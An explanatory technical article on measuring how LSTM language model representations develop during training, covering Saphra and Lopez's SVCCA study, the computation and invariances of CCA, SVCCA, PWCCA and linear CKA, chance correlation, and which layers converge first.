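# Tracking LSTM Language Model Training with SVCCA and Related Similarity Measures

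## LSTM language models, their hidden states and the labels used to study them

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Many language models were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, before transformers largely replaced them. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network. It processes a text one word at a time and carries a numerical summary of the text so far from each word to the next. The standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), still covers LSTMs.

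An LSTM language model starts from random weights and is trained on raw text. It is given no grammar, yet the vectors inside the trained network carry information about parts of speech and verb agreement. Between 2017 and 2021, a few researchers studied how these vectors develop. They saved copies of a network during training and measured how similar the vectors in each copy were to those of the finished network, of another layer, or of a network trained for a different task. The central study is *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), and its network is the running example below.

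### From a word to a prediction

Take the sentence "These cats live in that house." Once a good language model has read as far as "that", it gives a fairly high probability to nouns such as "house" and a very low one to "of". Training consists of running text through the network, checking what probability it gave to the word that in fact came next, and adjusting the weights to raise that probability. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy,

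$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of predictions. The text itself supplies the right answers, so the procedure needs no human labels.

The network of Saphra and Lopez has a conventional form, which four lines describe:

$$h^e_t = \text{embedding}(x_t)$$
$$h^1_t,\, c^1_t = \text{LSTM}_1(h^e_t,\, h^1_{t-1},\, c^1_{t-1})$$
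$$h^2_t,\, c^2_t = \text{LSTM}_2(h^1_t,\, h^2_{t-1},\, c^2_{t-1})$$
$$\hat{x}_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(h^2_t)$$

The embedding layer, which Saphra and Lopez also call the encoder, is a lookup table with one vector per word. The word "that", for example, has the same vector in every sentence. The first LSTM layer combines this vector with its own output from the previous position to produce the first hidden state, h1. Since that previous output depended on all the earlier words, h1 summarises all the words so far. The second LSTM layer takes h1 as input and produces the second hidden state, h2, in the same way. The superscripts in the formulas are layer numbers, not powers. The softmax step then turns h2 into a score for every word in the vocabulary and rescales the scores to add up to one.

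Each LSTM layer also keeps a second vector, the cell state $c$, which works as its longer-term memory. Saphra (2021), in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the update:

$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot \tilde{c}_t \qquad h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

The layer computes three gates, $f$, $i$ and $o$, from the incoming vector and the previous hidden state, with every entry between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate content $\tilde{c}$ it adds, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state $h$. A layer can therefore keep information in its cell for many words while an output gate near 0 keeps it out of $h$. The comparisons with taggers in Saphra and Lopez's study use hidden states, so they could miss this information.

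The softmax step receives only h2, so earlier words can affect the prediction of the next word only through that vector. Saphra and Lopez therefore read the hidden state at "that" as a prediction about "house", while most earlier work had treated it as a record of "that" and the words before it. Which label to pair with each vector depends on this interpretation. At "that", the current-tag (the label of the word just read) is determiner, and the next-tag (the label of the next word) is noun.

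The predictive reading fits h2 best, because h1 reaches the output only through another layer. Both hidden states also feed into the next position, so some of the information in them may help predict words after the next one. The reading is weak for the embedding layer, because a vector that depends only on the word "that" can reflect only what usually follows "that".

### The running example and its checkpoints

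Saphra and Lopez trained their model on English Wikipedia, split into tokens (words and punctuation marks) and lowercased. They used 70 per cent of the text for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. To keep the vocabulary small, they dropped every sentence containing a word that occurred fewer than 100 times, then replaced the words that had become rare after this cut with a single "unknown" token. This left a training set of 227 million tokens, with about 20,000 distinct words. The rare words were mostly names, which can help identify an article's topic, so the filter probably made the topic of a passage somewhat harder to recognise.

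Training lasted 50 epochs, or full passes through the training text. It used plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of 40 stretches of text, each up to 35 tokens long. Dropout switched off a random fifth of the units at each step to discourage memorisation. Whenever the loss on the validation text rose, Saphra and Lopez cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of its value. The model's loss dips at these points, so a bend in a similarity curve at the same epoch may be due as much to the learning rate schedule as to anything about language.

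The layer sizes have to be inferred from a companion paper. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) describes a two-layer LSTM with the same corpus and matching settings. It has 200 units in the embedding layer and in each hidden layer, and its learning rate starts at 20. The two networks probably share these dimensions, in which case the model would be small even for its time, with about 3.9 million weights in the embedding table and about 320,000 in each LSTM layer.

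*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) wrongly calls the network a "BiLSTM", a bidirectional LSTM, which would read each text from both ends. The formulas above contain no backward pass through the text, so every hidden state depends only on the current word and earlier ones. With a backward pass, the model would already have read the next word by the time it had to predict it, and its hidden state could not count as a forecast.

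A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment of training. Saphra and Lopez examined the model at the end of every epoch, running it over the test text with dropout off. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) distinguish training time from sequence time in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. The weights change over training time. Over sequence time, as a trained network moves from word to word, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden and cell states change. The question of when an LSTM learns parts of speech concerns training time.

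The spacing of checkpoints limits what a study can detect. Saphra and Lopez's run uses 1,400 tokens per update, so a full epoch of roughly 160,000 updates passes before the first checkpoint. Later work on transformers suggests that a model can learn a lot in such a gap. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the earliest public checkpoint of their BERT models, at 20,000 updates, already held close to the final amount of information for many linguistic tasks. They trained 29 further checkpoints to cover the earlier updates and found the steepest gains between 1,000 and 10,000 updates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, also saved checkpoints of a RoBERTa model more often near the start of training. Updates in a transformer with much larger batches are not directly comparable to updates in a small LSTM, but "early" in Saphra and Lopez's curves still means the first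 few passes through 227 million tokens, and the curves do not show the very first steps of learning.

### One sentence, five sets of labels

To determine what a network has learned about language, a researcher needs a description of the language that does not depend on the network. Saphra and Lopez used five sets of labels for this. They illustrate the labels with an example sentence based on one in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks* (Bjerva, Plank and Bos, 2016), and they suppose that the example comes from an encyclopedia article called "pets".

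| Label set | Classes | These | cats | live | in | that | house | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | DET | NOUN | VERB | ADP | DET | NOUN | SYM |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | DT | NNS | VBP | IN | DT | NN | . |
| Semantic tag, coarse | 14 | DEM | ENT | EVE | ATT | DEM | ENT | LOG |
| Semantic tag, fine | 67 | PRX | CON | ENS | REL | DST | CON | NIL |
| Topic (source article) | 100 | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets |

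The coarse part-of-speech tags are familiar categories such as determiner, noun, verb and adposition. The fine set, from the Penn Treebank tradition, adds grammatical detail, with separate tags for the singular noun "house" (NN) and the plural noun "cats" (NNS). Semantic tags classify words by what they contribute to meaning. Both part-of-speech sets tag "these" and "that" as determiners, but the fine semantic tags mark "these" as pointing to something near (PRX) and "that" as pointing to something far (DST). "Cats" and "house" share a single semantic tag, for a concept, because the tag does not depend on number. Bjerva and colleagues devised these tags for semantic analysis across languages because parts of speech leave out information this analysis needs and include some that is irrelevant to it.

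Topic works differently. Every word takes the name of the article it came from, including "in" and the full stop.

The labels range from local to global, according to how much text a reader needs to assign them. Part of speech is the most local. The word itself often determines it, and where it does not, as with "live" in "live music", a neighbouring word usually does. Semantic tags can require more context. A comma may join items, separate alternatives or set off an apposition, each with its own tag, and telling these apart requires reading the phrases on either side. Topic is global. The word "cats" hints at an article about pets, but "house" hardly does, and a reader becomes confident only after a number of content words. This ordering is a judgement, and Saphra and Lopez did not measure it. It also does not cover the difference between coarse and fine tags within a set, which changes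 the number of classes more than the amount of text needed. They included both coarse and fine tags where they could, to check for effects of tagset size.

The label sets also differ in ways that could affect a comparison. The coarse parts of speech and the topics both label the 100 longest articles in Wikipedia, where the program spaCy assigned the parts of speech. The fine parts of speech and both semantic sets label another corpus, the Groningen Meaning Bank, where human annotators assigned the parts of speech and software assigned the semantic tags. The cleanest contrast available is therefore between coarse part of speech and topic, which cover the same words and sit at opposite ends of the scale. These two sets also have an advantage over the other three, because the language model was trained on the Wikipedia articles, and Saphra and Lopez point out that this may increase similarity.

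### Two ways to examine a checkpoint

Given a checkpoint and a set of labels, the more common procedure is to train a probe, also called a diagnostic classifier. The researcher freezes the network, collects its hidden states for a labelled text, and trains a small classifier to read the label off each one. In the simplest case, which Saphra writes out, the classifier is a single linear map,

$$\hat{y}_t = W h_t + b$$

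where training touches only $W$ and $b$. If the probe labels new words correctly, the information must have been in the hidden states. Liu and colleagues give the reason for keeping the classifier small: with few parameters of its own, its success is attributable to what the language model had already learned. Repeating the exercise at each checkpoint yields a curve of accuracy over training. What such a curve tracks is whether a label is recoverable. A network may carry a recoverable property that plays no part in its predictions, and a sufficiently powerful probe can pick it up all the same.

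Saphra and Lopez preferred to compare networks with one another. They trained a tagger, a separate LSTM that learns from scratch to predict one kind of label, and ran it and the language model on the same 191,000-token test text. Each layer produces an activation matrix with one row per token and one column per unit. A similarity score reduces two such matrices to a single number. Saphra and Lopez computed theirs by finding directions in the two matrices that correlate as strongly as possible. The language model's matrix can also be compared with one from the same layer at the end of training, from a different layer, or from a language model with different starting weights.

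The tagger comparison assumes that if a language model's hidden states encode part of speech, they must resemble those of a network trained only to tag it. This does not necessarily follow, because two networks could both encode part of speech but arrange it differently. Saphra later acknowledged that no theory guarantees high similarity scores between layers with the same role, though they tend to occur in practice. An advantage of the method is that once a tagger is trained, the comparison can use any text, labelled or not. It also requires training fewer models than probing does. Three layers, five label sets and 50 checkpoints would require 750 separate probes, but only five taggers.

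### The studies in order, 2017 to 2021

This line of work began with *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the similarity score that Saphra and Lopez later used. Its experiments were mostly on image classifiers, and language appears only in one appendix figure, which covers a stacked LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of annotated English. In June 2018, Morcos and colleagues proposed a weighted version of the score and applied it to LSTM language models trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a larger corpus.

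Saphra and Lopez first reported on taggers in *Language Models Learn POS First* (2018), a three-page paper presented at a workshop in Brussels in November 2018. It covers only part of speech and topic. Its two-layer LSTM trained on 1.6 gigabytes of Wikipedia and used the same weights for the embedding layer and the softmax step. The longer study, with all five label sets, followed as a preprint that month, and the published version, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2019), appeared at the NAACL conference in Minneapolis in June 2019. Kornblith and colleagues proposed another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) in May 2019.

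Saphra and Lopez then turned to other methods. Their 2019 sparsity paper examines how training concentrates activations and gradients in a few units. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (April 2020) measures how far the meanings of two words interact inside an LSTM. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (October 2020) uses artificial languages to test whether LSTMs build on short familiar phrases to learn longer ones. Saphra's 2021 thesis reprints the similarity, composition and sparsity papers with comments. In one comment, Saphra leaves open whether a language model that resembles a tagger more closely is also better at predicting the next word.

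## How SVCCA, projection-weighted CCA and CKA are computed

Similarity scores normally run from 0 to 1. They cannot be computed by comparing two activation matrices entry by entry, because the columns, one per unit, do not correspond. For example, unit 17 of a language model has no particular relation to unit 17 of a tagger. Even two language models that differ only in their random starting weights usually end up with similar information in different units. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that researchers normally treat the numbering of units as arbitrary.

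The measures below therefore compare directions instead of single units. A direction is a weighted sum of a layer's units, such as unit 3 plus half of unit 8, with one value per token. The measures differ mainly in how much extra weight they give directions along which the layer's output varies a lot.

Consider two layers, A and B, with two units each, and a text of four tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 10 & -1 \\ -10 & 1 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 10 & -1 \\ -10 & -1 \\ -10 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

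As before, rows are tokens and columns are units. Four tokens would be far too few in practice, so suppose these rows repeat throughout a long text, which doesn't change any score. In both layers, the first unit has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The first unit is the same in A and B, but the second units are uncorrelated with each other. A and B therefore share half of their directions but 99 per cent of their variance, and a similarity score has to give more weight to one of these facts than to the other.

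### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician Harold Hotelling. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two activation matrices with $n$ rows. The first step is to centre them, by subtracting from every column its own mean. CCA then looks for a direction in each layer such that the two correlate as strongly as possible over the tokens:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v} \frac{\langle Xw,\; Yv \rangle}{\|Xw\| \, \|Yv\|}$$

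Here $w$ and $v$ hold the weights on the units, $Xw$ and $Yv$ are the resulting columns of values, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product. The maximum, $\rho_1$, is the first canonical correlation. Each later one is the highest correlation between directions that are uncorrelated with the pairs already found, until the narrower layer has no directions left. Two 200-unit layers have 200 canonical correlations, in descending order.

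Geometrically, Raghu and colleagues treat a unit as a vector with one coordinate per token, and a layer as the subspace that its units span. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) explain in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* that the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two subspaces. If the subspaces coincide, all the cosines are 1, whichever units each network uses to span them.

In practice nobody searches for the directions one at a time. The usual method starts by whitening each matrix, which means transforming it so that its columns become uncorrelated and all have length 1:

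$$Q_X = X (X^\top X)^{-1/2} \qquad Q_Y = Y (Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}$$

The canonical correlations are then the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, a small matrix with one row per unit of the first layer and one column per unit of the second. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the singular values are the stretch factors along those axes.

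In the example the columns are already centred and uncorrelated, so whitening only has to divide the first column of each layer by its length, 20, and the second by its length, 2. The result is

$$Q_A^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values 1 and 0. Mean CCA, the plain average of the canonical correlations, is therefore 0.5. Whitening has removed all trace of the fact that the shared direction had a hundred times the variance of the others.

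### SVCCA and its 99 per cent rule

Raghu and colleagues were concerned that many directions in a layer are close to pure noise. They imagine comparing a layer of 50 directions with two different layers of 200. Both of the larger layers contain the same 50 directions, but in one of them the other 150 are noise, while in the other they are useful. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations in either case. To tell such cases apart, one first has to know how many directions matter within each layer, and for this they used the SVD. Singular vector CCA, or SVCCA, runs as follows:

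1. Centre the columns of $X$ and $Y$.
2. Decompose each matrix by SVD, $X = U_X \Sigma_X V_X^\top$, and keep the largest singular directions up to the 99 per cent mark.
3. Whiten what remains. After an SVD this takes no further work, because the kept columns of $U_X$ are already uncorrelated and of length 1.
4. Take the singular values of $U_X^\top U_Y$, using only the kept columns, as the canonical correlations.
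5. Average them.

Raghu and colleagues define the 99 per cent threshold in step 2 in two ways. In the main text of their paper, they keep enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance, where the variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value. In the appendix, they keep enough directions for the sum of their unsquared singular values to reach 99 per cent of the total.

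The two readings give different SVCCA scores for layers A and B, which each have singular values 20 and 2. Under the variance rule, the first direction accounts for 400/404 of the total, just over 99 per cent, so the rule drops the second direction from both layers. The remaining directions match perfectly, and SVCCA is 1.0. Under the singular-value rule, the first direction accounts for 20/22 of the total, about 91 per cent, so both directions stay and SVCCA is 0.5, the same as mean CCA.

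These numbers are close to the threshold, but the rules can also keep different numbers of directions in wider layers. If the singular values of a 200-unit layer were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the variance rule would keep 47 directions and the singular-value rule 189. Saphra and Lopez write that they kept 99 per cent of the variance, and Klabunde and colleagues describe the method the same way, so the variance rule is probably the better guide to the published LSTM results.

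Papers also differ on step 5. Raghu and colleagues' formula divides the sum of the correlations by the size of the smaller layer. Read literally, this would give A and B a score of 0.5 even under the variance rule, because it would divide one perfect correlation by two units. Klabunde and colleagues divide by the number of directions kept, which gives 1.0. Saphra and Lopez compute only some of the top canonical directions. They call the number of directions a hyperparameter (a setting that the researcher picks) and do not state its value. Because the correlations come in descending order, averaging over fewer of them raises the score.

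For these reasons, SVCCA scores are hard to compare across papers. Comparisons within a study are safer, but the 99 per cent rule can complicate them too. If a layer's variance becomes more concentrated or more spread out during training, the rule keeps a different number of directions at different checkpoints, which may partly explain changes in the SVCCA score.

### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos and colleagues objected to the plain average in step 5, which weights every remaining direction equally. They compared layers at successive checkpoints with their final states, in image classifiers and LSTM language models, and found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off. They then ran CCA between a layer's state at an early checkpoint and its state halfway through training, and separated the 100 most correlated directions from the 100 least correlated.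 The top 100 remained stable for the rest of training, while the bottom 100 quickly became uncorrelated with the layer's later states.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions are noise that the network does not need. This is plausible, since performance no longer depended on whatever was still changing, but they did not test it by removing those directions. Raghu and colleagues had run a closer test on an image classifier. They projected a layer of 512 units onto its first 25 SVCCA directions and kept nearly the same accuracy without retraining.

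Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \, \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i} \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction of layer $X$, written as a column with one value per token and scaled to length 1. The column for unit $j$ is $x_j$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large when many units, or a few units with large outputs, vary with $h_i$ across the tokens.

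In the example, A's first canonical direction has a dot product of 20 with the first unit and 0 with the second, so its weight is 20. The second direction has weight 2. PWCCA is therefore (20 × 1 + 2 × 0)/22, or about 0.91. The weights are proportional to the directions' standard deviations, 10 and 1, not their variances. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of the variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ can explain. For A and B that share is 100/101, or 0.99.

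The weights come only from the first layer, $X$, so PWCCA of $X$ with $Y$ can differ from PWCCA of $Y$ with $X$. A study that uses PWCCA should report which layer supplied the weights.

To test PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues built artificial layers of 200 units and 2,000 data points. The layers shared between 20 and 199 directions, and the rest were independent noise. As the proportion of noise grew, the plain average fell steeply and PWCCA stayed fairly constant, with SVCCA in between. However, the researchers made the noise smaller in magnitude than the signal, so a measure that gives less weight to weak directions was bound to do well. They defend this choice by pointing out that networks usually still work after their smallest weights are removed. In real LSTMs, the weighting also noticeably changes the shape of the convergence curves.

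### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares $XX^\top$ with $YY^\top$, where $X$ and $Y$ are centred. Each of these products has one entry for every pair of tokens. The entry is the dot product of the two tokens' hidden states, which is high when the vectors are large and point in a similar direction. CKA doesn't need to match units, because the rows and columns of both products correspond to tokens.

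The first and second tokens have a dot product of 99 in both layer A and layer B. The first and third tokens have a dot product of −99 in A and −101 in B. The other dot products are just as close, so the two layers arrange the four tokens in nearly the same way.

Written out, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \; \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula contains only products between units, because the sum of $XX^\top$ times $YY^\top$, entry by entry, equals $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$. This saves a great deal of memory. For the 191,000 tokens in Saphra and Lopez's comparison text, each token table would have about 36 billion entries, whereas $Y^\top X$ for two 200-unit layers has 40,000.

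For A and B, the only nonzero entry of $B^\top A$ is 400, so the numerator is 160,000. The denominator is 400² + 4² = 160,016, so linear CKA is about 0.9999.

Why the score is so high becomes clear when the formula is rewritten in terms of singular directions. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th singular direction of $X$ and $\lambda_X^i$ the square of its singular value, which is proportional to its variance. Kornblith and colleagues put the mean squared canonical correlation and linear CKA side by side:

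$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1} \sum_{i,j} \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2 \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

where $p_1$ is the number of units in the narrower layer. Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between the directions of the two layers. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the two variances. In the example, an overlap between the large directions counts 10,000 times as much as one between the small directions would.

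Suppose a third layer, C, contains A's large direction with a variance of only 1, and an unrelated direction with a variance of 100. C carries the same information about A as B does, but most of C's variance is unrelated to A.

| Measure | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, variance rule | 1.0 | 0 |
| SVCCA, singular-value rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA, weights from A | 0.91 | 0.91 |
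| PWCCA, weights from the other layer | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

The scores in the SVCCA rows are averages over the directions kept. Under the variance rule, SVCCA keeps only the unrelated direction of C, so it gives a similarity of zero. The example is extreme, but it shows that the choice of measure can greatly change the result for the same layers.

### Changes that leave a score the same

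A useful measure should give the same score to two layers that differ only in unimportant ways, such as the order of their units. Swapping two units of an LSTM layer, together with all the weights into and out of them, leaves every prediction unchanged. So does flipping the sign of a hidden unit, if the weights that read it flip too. Training from different random weights can therefore produce the same network in a huge number of arrangements, so a score that depended on the arrangement would be meaningless.

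The measures go beyond this, and they differ in how far.

| Change to a layer | Mean CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to a unit | same | same | same | same |
| Reordering the units | same | same | same | same |
| Multiplying all units by one positive number | same | same | same | same |
| Rotating or reflecting the layer | same | same | can change | same |
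| Any other invertible linear map | same | same only if the same directions survive step 2 | can change | can change |

An invertible linear map replaces the units with weighted sums of themselves, from which the original units can be recovered. Rotations preserve all distances between tokens, while other invertible maps can stretch some directions and shrink others. The PWCCA column applies to the layer that supplies the weights. An invertible map of the other layer does not change the score. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the units, but this looks like a mistake, because each weight is a sum over all units, which does not depend on their order.

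Multiplying A's second unit by ten is an invertible linear map, the case in the bottom row. Mean CCA between A and B stays at 0.5, but PWCCA, with weights from A, falls from 0.91 to 0.5, and linear CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0.71. SVCCA under the variance rule happens to stay at 1.0 because the single direction kept from B still has a perfect match in A.

Raghu and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next step in a network usually multiplies the layer's output by a weight matrix $W$. If the output changes from $X$ to $XA$, where $A$ is now any invertible matrix, changing the weights to $A^{-1}W$ leaves the result of that multiplication the same. The argument also applies to an LSTM language model, where the softmax step and the gates both multiply the hidden state by weight matrices.

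Although the next step could undo any such map, the LSTM layer could not in general have produced the transformed output. Its gates and tanh act on each unit separately, which keeps every hidden unit between −1 and 1 and ties it to its own memory cell. Reordering units and flipping their signs are exact symmetries of the layer, but most rotations and stretches are not. Using a measure that ignores rotations and stretches is therefore a choice about what should count as the same representation.

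### A theorem about wide layers, and an argument about variance

Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections to measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. The first is a theorem. Let $X$ and $Y$ be activation matrices with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, both of rank $n$, which requires at least as many units as data points. If a measure $s$ gives $X$ and $XA$ the same score for every invertible $A$, then $s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$ for every $Z$, so the measure cannot distinguish any two such layers.

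The proof extends $X$ to a square invertible matrix $X'$ by adding rows that form a basis for the directions its existing rows don't span, and extends $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. Let $A = X'^{-1} Y'$. Then $X'A = Y'$, and the top $n$ rows of this equation give $XA = Y$. So $Y$ is $X$ after an invertible linear map, and the two must receive the same score.

For CCA, the theorem means that if two layers each have enough units, the directions in each can reproduce any pattern over the tokens. The layers then span the same space, and all their canonical correlations equal 1, even if one of the networks has never been trained.

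The problem occurs in convolutional image networks, where a layer may have more units than the training set has images. It does not occur in Saphra and Lopez's study, which used 191,000 tokens and layers of probably 200 units, but it would if CCA were computed on only a few sentences.

The second objection applies at any number of tokens. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the variance of a direction carries information and that whitening discards it. They point out that even in a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the input directions with the highest variance, so a network that takes a layer's output as input will not treat all its directions alike. Networks with different random starting weights also develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that these directions are not accidental. Distances between examples inside a network, which depend mostly on the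 high-variance directions, have also been useful in practice, for instance in transferring the style of one image to another. A measure that ignores variance gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their highest-variance directions or only in their lowest-variance ones.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that linear CKA matched corresponding layers of image networks far better than the CCA measures did, but had no such advantage in transformers.

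Their argument shows that variance can matter, but not that a direction's importance is proportional to it. The softmax step can give large weights to a direction with little variance. Suppose that the second direction of layer A recorded whether a quotation was still open. It would barely affect most hidden states, but it would determine whether a closing quotation mark was likely. Linear CKA between the two layers would still be 0.9999, even though layer B lacks this direction. That is a serious drawback for tracking when a model learns a rare grammatical distinction, and SVCCA under the variance rule shares it. Mean CCA would fall, but it would fall just as much if the missing direction were noise.

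### Chance correlation

Two unrelated layers can have high canonical correlations. CCA chooses the weighted sums of each layer's units that correlate most, and with many units and few tokens, some will correlate strongly by chance. The theorem about wide layers describes the extreme case.

For independent data the size of the effect is known. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, give the value that the largest squared canonical correlation approaches when both layers consist of independent Gaussian noise. Taking the square root gives

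$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}\left(1 - \frac{q}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right)}$$

for layers of $p$ and $q$ units and $n$ tokens, provided that $p + q$ is less than $n$. With 200 units on each side and 1,000 tokens, each of the two terms is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the largest correlation is about 0.8. With 191,000 tokens it is about 0.065.

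SVCCA reports the average correlation rather than the maximum, so the average chance correlation is more relevant. Bao and colleagues also give the full distribution of the correlations, from which this average can be calculated. The table below includes a rough value for linear CKA. This value assumes that all 200 units have equal variance, in which case the expected CKA is close to $p/(n+p)$.

| Tokens | Largest canonical correlation | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
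|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 191,000 | 0.065 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate the same effect with a simulation of 100 variables on one side, 150 on the other and 500 observations. The true correlations are all zero, but the squared sample correlations spread from about 0.01 to 0.75, according to the formula. They warn that clearly nonzero canonical correlations do not show that two data sets are related.

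Chance also distorts real correlations. Bao and colleagues show that when only a few directions are truly shared, a true correlation below a certain threshold does not appear as a separate value among the largest sample correlations. With 200 units on each side, the threshold is 0.5 for 1,000 tokens and about 0.03 for 191,000. Sample correlations overestimate true values above the threshold, so with 1,000 tokens, a true value of 0.6 appears as roughly 0.81.

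SVCCA reduces the problem by dropping directions, which leaves fewer to search over. The size of the reduction depends on whether the 99 per cent rule is applied to variance or to singular values. In the earlier example, where the singular values fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the variance rule keeps 47 directions, and the largest chance correlation at 1,000 tokens would be about 0.42. The singular-value rule keeps 189 directions, which would raise it to about 0.78.

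Hidden states are not Gaussian, but this matters little, since the limiting distribution also holds for many other kinds of data. The assumption that observations are independent is a bigger problem, because Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that it can be relaxed only slightly, and neighbouring tokens clearly violate it. An LSTM computes each hidden state partly from the previous one, and the words of a passage share a topic, so 191,000 consecutive tokens contain fewer than 191,000 independent observations. If the effective number were a tenth of the token count, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.2 instead of 0.065, and the average about 0.09 instead of 0.03. The true effective number is unknown and probably varies between layers, since some retain information for longer than others.

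A more direct approach is to measure the chance level on the data at hand. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends permutation, which means repeatedly shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that its hidden states no longer line up with the right tokens, and recomputing the score each time. The paper shows that this removes the inflation caused by width for both CKA and the CCA measures, each of which has its own chance level. For LSTMs, shuffling single tokens would still underestimate the chance level, because it also destroys the resemblance between neighbouring hidden states. Shifting one whole matrix by several thousand tokens would break the alignment but keep neighbours together.

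Neither procedure removes the similarity that comes from reading the same words. Two networks that process the same text will have related hidden states even if one has learned nothing useful, because a word such as "house" appears at the same positions for both. Saphra and Lopez dealt with this by training taggers on shuffled labels. They found that these taggers still resembled the language model to some degree, and suggest that the structure of the input text shapes the hidden states even when the labels are random.

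## Which layers settle first when each is compared with its own final state

The simplest way to use a similarity score is to compare each layer's activation matrix at every checkpoint with the same layer's matrix at the end of training. This gives one curve per layer, and the layer whose curve gets close to 1 soonest has settled, or converged, first. The comparison needs no labels and no second network.

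Saphra and Lopez explain in their introduction why the order matters. Other researchers had found that the lower layers of language networks carry parts of speech, while higher layers carry categories that depend more on context. If lower layers also settle first, as Raghu and colleagues reported, a network probably learns parts of speech before those other categories. In Saphra and Lopez's own LSTM, however, the lower of the two recurrent layers settled slightly later.

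### Image networks and a first LSTM

Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One was a plain convolutional network, and the other was a residual network, in which skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. At each saved step, they measured how similar each layer was to every layer of the finished network. Making this many comparisons was practical because SVCCA requires no extra training, whereas some earlier methods required training an auxiliary network for each comparison.

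In both classifiers, the layers nearest the input approached their final state first and later layers broadly followed in order, a pattern called bottom-up convergence. Raghu and colleagues noted an exception for the very top layers. They also traced some patterns in the scores to the architecture. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the output of the layer before them, had almost perfect similarity scores with that layer, and skip connections made layers in the residual network resemble earlier ones. Neighbouring layers are therefore not independent, so each one adds less evidence for the ordering than an independent case would.

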